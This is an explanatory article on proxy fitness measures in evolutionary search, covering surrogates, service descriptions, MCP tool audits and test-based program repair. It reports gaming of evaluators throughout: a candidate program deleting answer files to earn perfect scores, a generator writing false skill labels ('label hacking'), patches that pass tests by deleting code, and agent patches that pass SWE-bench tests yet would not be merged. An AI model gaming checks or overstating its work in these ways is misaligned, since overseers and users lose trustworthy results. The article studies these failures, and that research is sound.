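# Proxy fitness measures in evolutionary search

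## What is a proxy fitness measure, and why select on one?

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that look for a good solution to a problem by imitating natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives each one a score, called its fitness, and breeds new candidates from those that scored well. Engineers have used these methods to design a spacecraft antenna and to control container cranes. Eiben and Smith review these and other cases in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*.

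Ideally, an evolutionary search would measure every candidate's fitness by testing it on the real task. That is often too slow or too dangerous, so the search uses a substitute, called a proxy fitness measure, such as a simulator result or a statistical model's prediction.

### The evolutionary loop

Suppose a team wants a four-legged robot to walk. The obvious score is how far the robot gets before it falls, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses this score to explain the idea. The team has already built the body and needs only a controller, the program that drives the motors. Twelve numbers determine the gait: for each leg, how far it swings, how high it lifts and when in the cycle it moves.

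That list of twelve numbers is the genotype, the form in which the computer stores and alters a candidate. The phenotype is what the numbers produce, here a working controller in a robot. The search varies genotypes and scores phenotypes. For robots, Eiben and Smith add behaviour as a step between phenotype and fitness, because the same controller will behave differently on a different floor.

The loop starts with a population of, for example, 100 random lists. The review *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) divides scoring a list into four steps: translate the genotype into a controller or a body, put the robot in its environment, let it act for a while, and compute a number from what it did. Selection then keeps the 50 best walkers as parents. Variation produces 50 children from them, partly by recombination (a child takes some of its numbers from one parent and some from the other) and partly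 by mutation (the program changes a number by a small random amount). The parents and children make up the next generation, and the program repeats the process until the robot walks well enough or time runs out.

Only the score in this loop refers to walking. With a different score, the same selection and variation code could breed timetables. In nature, biologists observe fitness afterwards by seeing which organisms survived and reproduced, but in an evolutionary algorithm, as Eiben and Smith point out, someone has to define it in advance, and that definition drives the rest of the process.

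### True fitness, proxy fitness and the proxy gap

Say the robot is meant to carry tools around a building site. Its true fitness is how well it does this in use, over months and in all weather. Nobody has that number while the search is running. The closest substitute is a live evaluation, which means running the candidate under the conditions of real use, such as for an afternoon on the site, and measuring what it does. Even that gives only a sample of the robot's performance, and *Evolutionary Robotics* warns that a score taken directly from a physical robot can depend on uncontrolled conditions, such as the light in the room.

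Proxy fitness is the score that selection uses in place of true fitness. The evaluator is the program, model or procedure that computes this score. The proxy gap is the difference between the selected candidates' performance as estimated by the proxy and their actual performance in use. For example, if the selected controller covers 40 metres in a simulator but falls over after 6 metres on site, the gap is 34 metres.

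The word "selected" matters in that definition because an evaluator can be accurate about most of the population and still be badly wrong about the few candidates it ranks highest. In a protein engineering example from *Janus* (2026), a model trained on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein guided a search for brighter ones. As the search moved away from those variants, the predicted score of the selected proteins rose to about 5.6 while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

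### The stand-ins, from farthest to nearest

Five kinds of evidence commonly stand in for live use. Roughly in order of distance from it, starting with the most remote, they are:

- A description is a statement of what a candidate does ("walks on gravel at one metre per second"), which the evaluator reads without running anything; it covers the claimed abilities and offers no evidence that the claims are true.
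- A learned prediction comes from a surrogate model, which has learned from earlier evaluations to estimate the fitness of new candidates; it takes in the twelve numbers and how they resemble past cases, but no actual behaviour, and it is unreliable for gaits unlike any in its training data.
- A simulated test feeds the controller prepared inputs, such as a reading that the body is tipping left, and checks the response; it catches what the controller really outputs in those cases, though not in any others, and not what the output would lead to.
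- A simulator runs the candidate over time in a model of its surroundings, so that a whole walk and a whole fall are open to measurement, but only under the physical effects that the programmers put in.
- A record of past use holds real outcomes from real conditions, but only for the candidates that somebody chose to deploy and the situations that happened to arise.

A proxy can approximate real outcomes directly, or it can approximate another proxy. Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, train a predictor on an organisation's records of past decisions and their outcomes, then evolve new decision strategies against the predictor. They try only the best strategies in the real world and add the results to the training data. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution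 Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, evolve controllers that decide when and where to add chlorine to drinking water. They score the controllers on a neural network that imitates a hydraulic simulator called EPANET. The simulator is itself an approximation of the real pipes, so two approximations separate a controller's score from its performance in a real water system.

### Why not test every candidate live?

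People select on a proxy mostly to save time. If the program scores every candidate in every generation, a population of 100 over 200 generations requires 20,000 evaluations. These take about 14 days of continuous running at one minute each, or 200 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. Reusing the old scores of surviving parents would roughly halve both figures. One run is seldom enough, since the method relies on chance and a single success may be luck. Ten runs at a minute per evaluation would occupy the robot for about 20 weeks, while the faster evaluator would need a little over half an hour.

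A physical robot would also wear out before a search that long finished. *Evolutionary Robotics* puts the realistic limit at a few hundred evaluations on a physical machine, because they have to run in real time and the hardware eventually breaks. Owen, Stepney and colleagues describe the same problem for robot swarms in *Exploiting Loose Horizontal Coupling in Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*. A single swarm evaluation can take several minutes, and a search needs many thousands of them. They expect a full search to take hours, which is probably longer than the batteries would last, but by the arithmetic above it would take even longer.

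Digital candidates can be just as slow to evaluate. *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (Nian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evolves part of a search engine, and fully evaluating one candidate requires training a billion-parameter language model for five hours. Training a tiny model instead takes 20 minutes, which reduces the computing time for 100 candidates from 500 hours to 33.

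Some trials also cannot be repeated or undone. If one controller walks the robot off a ledge and breaks it, the other 99 cannot be tested on it. A doctor who has given a patient one treatment cannot undo it before trying the next. Software is easier to reset, as long as the files needed for the test are protected. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to evolve repairs for faulty programs. The evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files, but one candidate deleted those files when it ran. The evaluator then had nothing to compare against, and it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

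In other fields, live trials are too dangerous. Monsia and colleagues note that nobody can experiment on a working water network, because people depend on it and early generations of evolved controllers are close to random. The same reasoning applies to a device that doses insulin, so *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* (2024) uses a model of outcomes learned from historical data.

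In the water case, some results also arrive too late to guide the search. Chlorine reacts with organic matter to form byproducts, and high concentrations of these correlate with bladder, liver and colon cancer. Cancers take years to appear, which is too long to wait between generations, so Monsia and colleagues use a three-day simulation to score whether chlorine stays within its limits, how evenly it spreads, how much the controller uses and how smoothly it doses.

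### Where a gap comes from

A proxy can fail by measuring the wrong quantity. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some ending with a somersault to travel further. The simulator computed their speed correctly, but speed was a poor definition of walking. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

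A proxy can also fail because it measures the right quantity under the wrong conditions. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, speed through the water was a reasonable thing to reward. But his simulator advanced in small time steps, and its errors accumulated when a body part moved fast, so creatures that twitched tiny limbs gained energy from the errors and swam at impossible speeds. Rewording the goal would not have helped, because the fault was in the simulated water. The building-site robot would have a milder version of this problem if the team simulated dry concrete and the site turned out to be wet clay.

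The remaining source of error is noise. The same controller on the same floor can walk 9 metres in one trial and 13 in the next because it started on a different foot. If the trials are independent, averaging 16 of them cuts the typical random error to a quarter but takes 16 times as much evaluation. Averaging doesn't fix the other two faults. More trials on simulated concrete only make the estimate for concrete more precise, and a tall creature that scores well by falling will still score well.

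Real proxies tend to have more than one of these faults. In the chlorine study, the score leaves out infection risk, the most important danger, because that risk depends on random contamination and Monsia and colleagues could not calculate it reliably at each step. They avoided noise by scoring the wrong quantity, and checked infection risk only at the end, on the finished controllers.

### Why a wrong score can still select well

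A proxy does not need to give the right values if selection depends only on how candidates rank. Suppose four controllers would walk 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres on the site, and a simulator overestimates each distance by 10 metres. A rule that keeps the best two still keeps the same two. Algorithms that select this way are common, and *Speeding-up Evolutionary Algorithms to solve Black-Box Optimization Problems* (2023) calls them rank-based. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) observe in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy* that CMA-ES, a widely used method for numerical problems, needs only a correct ranking of the offspring. A surrogate for it can therefore learn the order of past candidates and ignore their scores.

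This does depend on the selection rule. Eiben and Smith describe one in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Under that rule, the extra 10 metres remove most of the selection pressure, even though the controllers are still ranked correctly. With the true distances, the best controller gets 40% of the chances and the worst gets 10%. With the inflated distances, they get 28% and 22%.

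Small errors, however, can ruin selection if they change the order of the candidates. Suppose three controllers walk 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 metres, and a predictor estimates 10.3, 10.1 and 10.2. Every estimate is within 30 centimetres of the true distance, but selecting the highest one picks the worst controller. *Which Surrogate Works for Empirical Performance Modelling?* (2019) found that one type of neural network made predictions close to the true values but still ranked similar candidates in the wrong order.

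People who build proxies often check whether a proxy ranks candidates correctly before they check how accurate its scores are. Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, measures the share of candidate pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the full evaluation. A more common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they have no consistent relation and −1 when one reverses the other. In car design, according to *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026), industry typically wants a correlation above 0.9 before it will trust a surrogate in production.

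In the search-engine study, the proxy was useless for forecasting programs' actual scores but ranked the programs well. Each program gives every document a short code, which a language model must then produce in answer to a query. The score is how often the right document appears in the first 100 results, and the proxy is that score measured with a tiny model instead of a large one. The starting program scored 52% with the tiny model and 86% with the large one, but across 21 programs the two rankings correlated at 0.90. The program that Nian and colleagues selected on the proxy raised the large model's score to 91%.

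The proxy and the large model agreed only for the kind of candidate they had checked. When the search could also rewrite the training objective, the formula that defines what the model should learn, all five of the evolved programs they examined beat their starting point on the proxy but did worse than the original system on the large model. One raised the proxy score from 52% to 63% but lowered the large model's score to 76%. This is probably because both models have to learn the same document codes, so better codes help both, but a training objective that suits a tiny model may not suit one a thousand times its size.

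Nian and colleagues also had a measure that took even less compute, the share of documents that end up with the same code as another document. Fewer such collisions went with better retrieval, with a rank correlation of −0.86, nearly as strong as the tiny model's. They chose not to select on it. A program that assigns codes at random also produces few collisions, but its codes carry no meaning for the language model to learn. A search that rewarded low collision rates could easily have settled on such programs, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure tends to fail once people optimise for it.

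## How does selection on descriptions work, and what if a description is wrong?

A description is the easiest proxy to score, but it is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. *Creating a Digital Ecosystem* (Briscoe, 2007) sets out one detailed plan for selecting on descriptions. The plan, called Digital Ecosystems, is a design for software that would assemble business applications from smaller programs. The paper also explains why the software would not run its candidates.

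### Breeding combinations of services

The smaller programs are services, which other programs can call over a network. One service might encrypt data, and another might sell books. In Briscoe's design, every service comes with its code and a semantic description of what it does, written in a form that a computer can compare with other descriptions. A user who wants an application describes it in the same form. The user's computer then evolves a sequence of services whose combined descriptions match the request.

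*Digital Ecosystems* (Briscoe, 2009), a doctoral thesis on the same design, gives the example of a round trip from Edinburgh to Paris, Monte Carlo and London, with flights and hotels. No single airline or hotel covers the whole trip, so a candidate is a sequence of several services. Mutation inserts a service, removes one or swaps one for another. Recombination cuts two sequences and exchanges their tails. Neither operation changes the services themselves, so the search can only find better combinations of what companies already offer.

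The system builds the first generation from services stored on the user's computer and sequences it evolved for similar past requests. When the user runs the winning sequence, the network copies it to other users' computers, where it can seed their searches. A service that nobody uses moves to another computer at random, and after several such moves the system deletes it. A service's description therefore has to match a request before users can find out whether the service is useful.

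Briscoe says that fitness should ideally depend only on what a sequence does when it runs. But running every sequence in every generation would take too much computing power. Some services also cannot be tested with a trial run. Briscoe's example is a service that buys an item from an online retailer. A search that ran its candidates could place thousands of orders before it delivered anything to the user.

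Records of past use would be better evidence, but a new service has none. Briscoe plans to start with descriptions and give usage records more weight as they build up. Until then, the genotype stands in for the phenotype, and the description acts as "a guarantee of its expected behaviour". Nothing in the design enforces that guarantee. Briscoe mentions that automatic theorem proving could verify that a sequence meets the request, but notes that it is very slow.

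He calls the arrangement undesirable but temporary, and necessary to get the system working. Briscoe, Sadedin and De Wilde (2011), in *Digital Ecosystems*, repeated the passage almost word for word four years later. The arrangement is temporary for each service, which relies on its description until it has a record. In a busy marketplace new services keep arriving, so the system would always be evaluating some of them on their descriptions alone.

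### The fitness formula

Briscoe, Sadedin and Paperin (2007), in *Biology of Applied Digital Ecosystems*, tested the design in a simulation that reduced descriptions to numbers. A request R is a set of required values, and a candidate A is a set of attributes. The fitness formula is:

fitness(A, R) = 1 / (1 + Σ |r − a|)

For each required value r, the evaluator finds the candidate's nearest attribute a and takes the difference, then adds up these differences over the whole request. A perfect match has a sum of 0 and scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the sum grows.

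Suppose a user requests {25, 55} and two services are available. The first is described as {25, 54}, which is off by 1, so it scores 1/2. The second is described as {25, 50}, which is off by 5, so it scores 1/6. Now suppose the second description is accurate, but the first service actually delivers {25, 30}, which is off by 25. Its true score is 1/26.

| Service | Description | Score on description | What it delivers | True score |
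|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | {25, 54} | 0.50 | {25, 30} | 0.04 |
| Second | {25, 50} | 0.17 | {25, 50} | 0.17 |

The ranking of the two services reverses. Because the simulation selected in proportion to fitness, the first service is three times as likely to survive as the second. Based on the true scores, the second should be more than four times as likely to survive as the first.

As written, the formula also never penalises an extra claim, because adding an attribute to a description can only bring the nearest match closer or leave it unchanged. A service described as {25, 50, 54, 55} would score a perfect 1 here, whatever it delivered. The simulation did penalise long candidates, but it measured length by the number of services in a sequence, so a single service would not be penalised for making many claims.

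Even an accurate description can be selected for the wrong reasons, because the formula treats names as quantities. Briscoe's thesis translates some of the numbers into travel terms to show that they could represent real businesses. In this translation, 6 stands for a price of 60, 16 for an arrival in Paris and 12 for an arrival in London. With these codes, a flight to London when the user asked for Paris adds 4 to the sum, as much as a fare that is 40 too high.

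The simulation had 100 users, who each put five services on the network at the start and added another after every three requests. After 1,000 requests, the system was meeting requests with nearly 70% effectiveness. But the simulated services had no behaviour apart from their descriptions, so no description could be false. Briscoe and colleagues also assumed that users stated their needs accurately and always used the result. In a real network, a disappointed user might drop a service and slow its spread.

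The 70% therefore measures how well descriptions matched requests. It is evidence that the search can find good matches, but it could not have revealed a proxy gap. The simulation was designed to test whether the system developed like a biological ecosystem. Its designers did warn that a system driven mainly by its internal dynamics could evolve services that survive well inside it but are "useless in the real world".

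### Advertised quality of service

The Digital Ecosystems formula pools the attributes of all the services in a sequence without checking that one service's output can feed the next. Research on web service composition, which also builds applications from existing services, does include this check. In *Memetic EDA-Based Approaches to Comprehensive Quality-Aware Automated Semantic Web Service Composition* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019), each service's description lists its inputs and outputs along with its response time, cost, reliability and availability.

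Two services can connect if the first one's output is the same type as the second one's input, or a special case of it. For example, a service that needs a vehicle can accept a car. Each candidate is an ordering of the available services, which the program decodes into a workflow. The program builds a statistical model of the best orderings so far, draws new ones from it and improves some of them with small changes. It scores each workflow on how closely the connected outputs and inputs match and on the four quality values.

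This rules out combinations whose descriptions are incompatible, but the quality values are still only claims, and small errors in them can add up. Suppose an application needs five services in a row, each advertised as available 99% of the time, and failures are independent. The application should then be available about 95% of the time. If each service is really available 95% of the time, the application is available only 77% of the time, so overstating each service's availability by 4 percentage points overstates the application's by almost 18.

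Experiments in this field rarely test whether the advertised values hold. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark by combining service functions from two older benchmarks with quality values, such as response time, from a separate dataset, so nobody can run the combined services to check those values.

*Summary of a Literature Review in Scalability of QoS-Aware Service Composition* (Duboc, AlRebeish and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 47 papers on choosing services by quality. It defines a service's quality as what the service advertises in its service-level agreement, the contract between provider and customer. Thirty-three of the papers supported their claims with simulations, and the other 14 used tests or worked examples. Thirty measured the method's running time, but at most one measured how far services violated their promised quality.

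The review was about how well the methods cope with larger problems, so it did not compare advertised quality with measured quality. Its list of measurements suggests that researchers have mostly tested how well a search optimises the advertised values. They have rarely measured how far those values are from the truth, and the best available figures on false descriptions come from a newer kind of service.

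### How often are descriptions wrong?

Language models now call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and a plain-language description. The model has no access to the tools' code, so it chooses a tool from this information alone, much as Briscoe's search would choose a new service.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. About 11% had no description, which left 17,030 to audit.

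The detector gathers the code behind each tool, including helper functions up to three calls deep, and picks out sensitive operations such as sending data over a network. It does not run the tool. It prompts a language model to judge whether the description and the code agree, then separately whether they disagree. If the answers conflict, it uses a further query to weigh the arguments for each.

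Asking both ways was important, as Shi and colleagues found when they checked 400 of the detector's results by hand. A model asked only to confirm agreement caught 47% of the real mismatches, while one asked only to look for disagreement caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full method was right in 96.75% of cases.

It found 1,907 inconsistent tools among the 17,030, or 11.2%. They were on 775 servers, 35% of the total. The true rate may be a little higher. In the hand-checked sample, eight of the 200 tools the detector had flagged were consistent, and five of the 200 it had cleared were inconsistent. Applying those error rates to the whole audit gives about 13%, although an estimate that relies on only five missed cases is uncertain.

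The most common fault, at 35.4% of the cases, was overclaiming, where a description lists abilities that the code does not have. One tool for placing orders on a trading exchange was described as requiring the user's approval before each order, but its code submitted the order immediately.

Other descriptions left things out. One tool was described as converting PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploaded them to an outside company. Hidden effects like this accounted for about a quarter of the cases. Some descriptions were for the wrong tool, such as one that promised weather forecasts for a tool that looked up exchange rates.

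Shi and colleagues measured the 11.2% error rate in published tools, a pool that an evolutionary search might start from. They did not run a search, and the rate among the candidates that a search selects could be quite different.

### From single tools to selected sequences

Wrong descriptions are more likely to affect a sequence of tools than a single tool, because one mismatched tool can spoil the whole sequence. If a search drew five tools independently from the audited pool, each would have an 88.8% chance of matching its description. All five would match with probability 0.888⁵, or about 55%, so about 45% of sequences would contain at least one mismatch.

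Mismatches cluster by server, so real tools are not independent. Shi and colleagues found that 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the mismatches. They suggest that tools on the same server often share coding habits and templates. When a sequence takes several tools from one server, its mismatches tend to occur together, so more of the other sequences have none. In the extreme case, where all of a server's tools are either right or wrong and all five tools come from the same server, the chance of a mismatch would be 11.2%, the same as for a single tool. Clustering alone therefore makes 45% an overestimate for tools drawn at random.

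Evolutionary search selects for high scores, and overclaiming is the fault in a description that most directly raises a score. An overclaim raises the score whenever a user asks for the ability the tool lacks, while leaving out a side effect raises it only if the request rules that effect out, as when a user asks for a converter that keeps files on their own computer. A tool that can do more than its description lists will tend to be selected against, because the evaluator gives it no credit for the unlisted ability.

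Overclaimers made up about 4% of the audited tools. Suppose a population starts with that share, and overclaimers score 1 because they appear to match a request perfectly, while honest tools score 0.5 because they match it partly. If survival is proportional to fitness and there is no mutation, the ratio of overclaimers to honest tools doubles every generation. Overclaimers would make up 57% of the population after five generations and 98% after ten.

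The result depends on these scores, which are invented. If an accurately described tool already matches the request perfectly, a tool with an overstated description can only tie with it. Overstatement gives the greatest advantage when the request is difficult and no accurately described tool can meet it, which is also when a user would most want a search to find something new.

The wording of a description can decide which of several equally good services gets selected, even when nobody makes a false claim. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models choose among MCP servers that all did the same job. The models chose a server whose description met the paper's quality standard 72% of the time, against 20% by chance. Accuracy was part of that standard, so the result does not show that false descriptions win.

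Very small changes to a description can affect which tool a model chooses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five language models pairs of email tools that differed only in the name of one input. When they changed "to" into "recipient_id", the models chose that tool between 1% and 10% of the time, depending on the model, instead of the expected 50%. When they changed it to "receiver", the range was 35% to 51%. They also cite earlier work in which edits to a description raised a tool's usage more than tenfold.

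What the tools could do did affect the models' choices. When a request included a second person to copy in and only one tool had an input for that, all five models chose that tool. But a description contains both useful information and irrelevant wording, and both affect the score. A search that was free to rewrite descriptions could therefore raise its scores by changing the wording, without improving the tools.

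### Checking the descriptions first

One remedy is to check each service against its description before the search begins, which takes far less work than testing the candidates. With 100 services, there are 10 billion possible sequences of five if repeats are allowed, but only 100 descriptions to check.

Of the 200 tools that the detector cleared in the hand-checked MCP sample, 2.5% were mismatches. As a rough estimate, if a search drew five cleared tools independently, 12% of its sequences would contain a mismatch, compared with 45% before the audit. Selection would still favour any overclaimers that got through.

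The audit needs the source code, which a company selling a service may not want to share. It also checks each service separately, so it can miss cases where two services match their descriptions but fail together, for example because one sends dates in a format that the other misreads.

### When the search writes the descriptions

An audit at the start is not enough if the search keeps producing new descriptions. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues ran into this problem with ACES, a system that evolves programming puzzles (*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, 2023). Each puzzle is a short program that checks whether an answer is correct. In one example, the correct answer is the digits of 8⁸⁸, cut into strings of eight.

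ACES was designed to produce difficult and varied puzzles. It measures difficulty by having a language model try each puzzle 50 times. A puzzle that the model solves 10 times gets a difficulty score of 80 out of 100, and ACES discards any puzzle that the model never solves.

The variety of the puzzles depends on labels from a second model, the labeller, which classifies each puzzle by which of 20 programming skills it requires, such as recursion or geometry. Every combination of skills has its own cell in an archive. To make new puzzles, the program picks a target cell and takes existing puzzles from nearby cells as examples. It then prompts a third model, the generator, for harder puzzles that need the target skills.

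In early experiments, the generator also wrote the descriptions of its puzzles. When the program specified a particular combination of skills, the generator produced simple, generic puzzles but still listed those skills in the descriptions. The labeller followed the descriptions and put the puzzles in the wrong cells.

The search then spread the error. ACES picks its target cells evenly, so a puzzle alone in a rare cell serves as an example much more often than one that shares a common cell with hundreds of others. The false descriptions had put simple puzzles into rare cells, so the generator often received those puzzles as examples and produced more like them, including their misleading descriptions. Pourcel and colleagues call this label hacking.

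The difficulty score offered little protection because puzzles compete only with others in the same cell, so an easy puzzle in an otherwise empty cell has nothing to compete with. Pourcel and colleagues also thought of a way to game the difficulty score. A puzzle that accepted answers at random one time in 50 would look extremely hard, but they never saw this happen. In their experiments, the score computed by running the puzzle was reliable, unlike the label assigned by reading a description.

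Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having the generator write only the puzzle, not its description. After the solving model has found an answer, a language model that does not know the target skills writes the description, and the labeller works from that description. As a further check, they measured variety in ways that the search had not used for selection.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, gives a slightly different account. In this version, the problem appeared in a test that started with only three puzzles. The generator put the false claims in comments at the top of the code, and most of the archive filled with simple scripts unrelated to their labels. The fix was to hide the comments so that the labeller saw only the code. In both accounts, the fix stopped the labeller from reading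 the generator's own description of which skills a puzzle needed.

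## Does passing simulated tests mean that a program works?

Running a candidate program gives better evidence than reading its description, because the evaluator can measure what the program does. Evaluators usually run it on a set of input-output tests, called a test suite. Each test pairs a fixed input with the correct output, or with a property that a correct output must have. A test for a sorting program might use the list 3, 1, 2 as input and require 1, 2, 3 as output.

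Test suites rarely cover every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. Developers therefore test a small sample, so a search can produce a program that passes those tests but fails on other inputs.

Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from automated program repair, which searches for a patch, a change to the code that fixes a bug. Researchers usually try their systems on bugs that developers have already fixed, so they can compare each machine-made patch with a human one.

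### How GenProg evolves a patch

GenProg is one of the best-known program repair systems that use evolution. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues illustrate it in *GenProg* with a web server that has a security bug. A request that sends data to the server includes the data's length, and the server sets aside that much memory without checking the number. An attacker can give a negative length, overflow the memory, and crash the server or take control of it.

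GenProg needs the source code and two sorts of test. A negative test is one that the program currently fails. Here, it sends the attack and checks that the server is still running. Positive tests, such as fetching the home page, are ones that the program already passes, and they protect the behaviour that a patch should keep. The search then works like this:

1. GenProg runs all the tests and records which statements each one executes. In the example, only the attack reaches lines 13 to 17, so GenProg makes most of its changes there.
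2. It creates 40 variants of the program by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the program. It never writes a new statement. The assumption is that a program that lacks a check in one place probably has a similar check somewhere else.
3. It compiles each variant and runs the tests. A variant gets 1 point for each positive test it passes and 10 for each negative test. If it doesn't compile, it gets 0.
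4. It selects parents, favouring high scores, and recombines them in pairs. Each pair exchanges all the statements after a randomly chosen point in the suspect code. GenProg then mutates the results.
5. It repeats the scoring and breeding until a variant passes every test or ten generations have gone by. If it succeeds, it strips out any changes that make no difference to the test results.

In the example, another function in the same server already checks the length. GenProg eventually copies that check into the faulty function, and the new version passes every test.

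Without the positive tests, a server that refuses every request would pass, because the attack cannot crash it. Suppose there are six positive tests worth 1 point each and one negative test worth 10. The original server scores 6, a server that refuses everything scores 10, and a full repair scores 16. The useless server is therefore more likely than the original to become a parent, but GenProg can't return it as the answer because it fails the positive tests. In their experiment, Le Goues and colleagues also made the negative test stricter by requiring the server to deliver the home page after the attack.

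In one trial, GenProg repaired all 16 programs at least once. Each program had one negative test and usually two to six positive ones. On average, 77% of runs succeeded, and a successful run took about six minutes. In a larger trial, GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs at an average cost of $7.32 each, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

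### Plausible patches and correct patches

In both trials, a repair meant a patch that passed all the tests. Researchers now call such a patch plausible. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defines a correct patch as one that fixes the bug and changes nothing else. A plausible patch has the highest possible proxy fitness, but correctness is much closer to true fitness. A patch that is plausible but incorrect has overfitted the tests.

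Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of GenProg and two related systems: RSRepair, which makes random changes without breeding, and AE, which tries possible changes in a fixed order. They applied each patch, ran the program on the original test inputs and compared its outputs with the correct ones. They then read the patches that passed and wrote a new test to expose the fault in each one they judged incorrect.

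| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the patches did not produce the right outputs even for the tests they had supposedly passed, because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, a library for handling image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. They accepted any patch that returned 0, the usual code for "no error", whatever its output.

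Between 89% and 95% of the plausible patches were incorrect, depending on the system. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) gives the overfitting rate in this study as 92% to 98%. That range matches the share of bugs that each system failed to fix correctly, which includes bugs for which it found no plausible patch.

Nearly all the plausible patches deleted code. Of GenProg's 110, 104 were equivalent to removing one statement or block, or to making a function stop early. Typically, the test that triggered a bug was the only one that used the buggy feature, so removing the feature made the failure go away. One patch removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which brought back an old vulnerability that let attackers run their own code.

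Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove or skip code, to test how far deletion alone could go. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three. GenProg's evolutionary search did no better, with plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

The score was part of the problem. Most of the bugs had only one negative test, so a variant that was halfway to a fix still failed it and scored no better than the original program. When the score doesn't reward partial progress, an evolutionary search can become little better than a random one.

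In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations for using the same tests to produce and judge patches. They instead judged patches with held-out tests, which the search had not used. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. But novice programmers overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

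GenProg's critics had examined C programs, some with poor test scripts. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2016) looked for the same problem in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from well-tested Java projects. They ran Java versions of GenProg and Kali on 224 bugs, along with Nopol, which uses a logic solver to work out new conditions for "if" statements. The three systems produced 84 plausible patches for 47 of the bugs.

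One researcher compared each patch with the developers' fix and then defended the verdict to a colleague. If they had any doubt, they marked the patch as unknown. They judged 11 patches correct, 61 incorrect and 12 unknown. Patches from Nopol, which does not use evolution, also overfitted, so the problem can affect any search that accepts whatever passes the tests.

In one of these bugs, a function that should return a list of random samples sometimes crashed while filling the list. The Java version of Kali deleted the line that filled it. The function then returned a list of the right length with no samples in it, and passed because the test checked only the length.

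Researchers can disagree about whether a patch is correct. Ye and colleagues describe a patch that three repair systems produced for the same bug. One research team had called it correct, another had called it overfitted, and a third had left it undecided. After a discussion, two of the teams agreed that it was correct. A patch can also be correct without matching the developers' version. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, found that 45 of 177 correct machine-made patches differed in form from the developers' versions.

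Most of the plausible patches would still be incorrect if the doubtful verdicts were changed. In *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017) reject two of the Nopol patches that Martinez and colleagues accepted, which would reduce the number of correct patches from 11 to nine. If all 12 undecided patches were correct, there would be 23. Between 11% and 27% of the plausible patches were therefore correct.

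### Patches written by language models

GenProg could only rearrange existing code, whereas language models can read a bug report and write new code, so the old failure rates are a poor guide to how often language models fail. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measured how often language models' patches satisfy a project's maintainers. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.

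The patches came from AI agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a problem is solved. Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, describes it as 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects and labels it flawed. Some searches that evolve coding agents use scores on such benchmarks as their fitness measure.

METR had four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, review 296 of the agents' patches. They came from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it into the project. If not, they gave the main reason: it did not do its job, it broke other code, or it was poorly written.

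Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR reported each agent's results as a percentage of that figure. If they accepted 34% of an agent's patches, it would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score across the agents.

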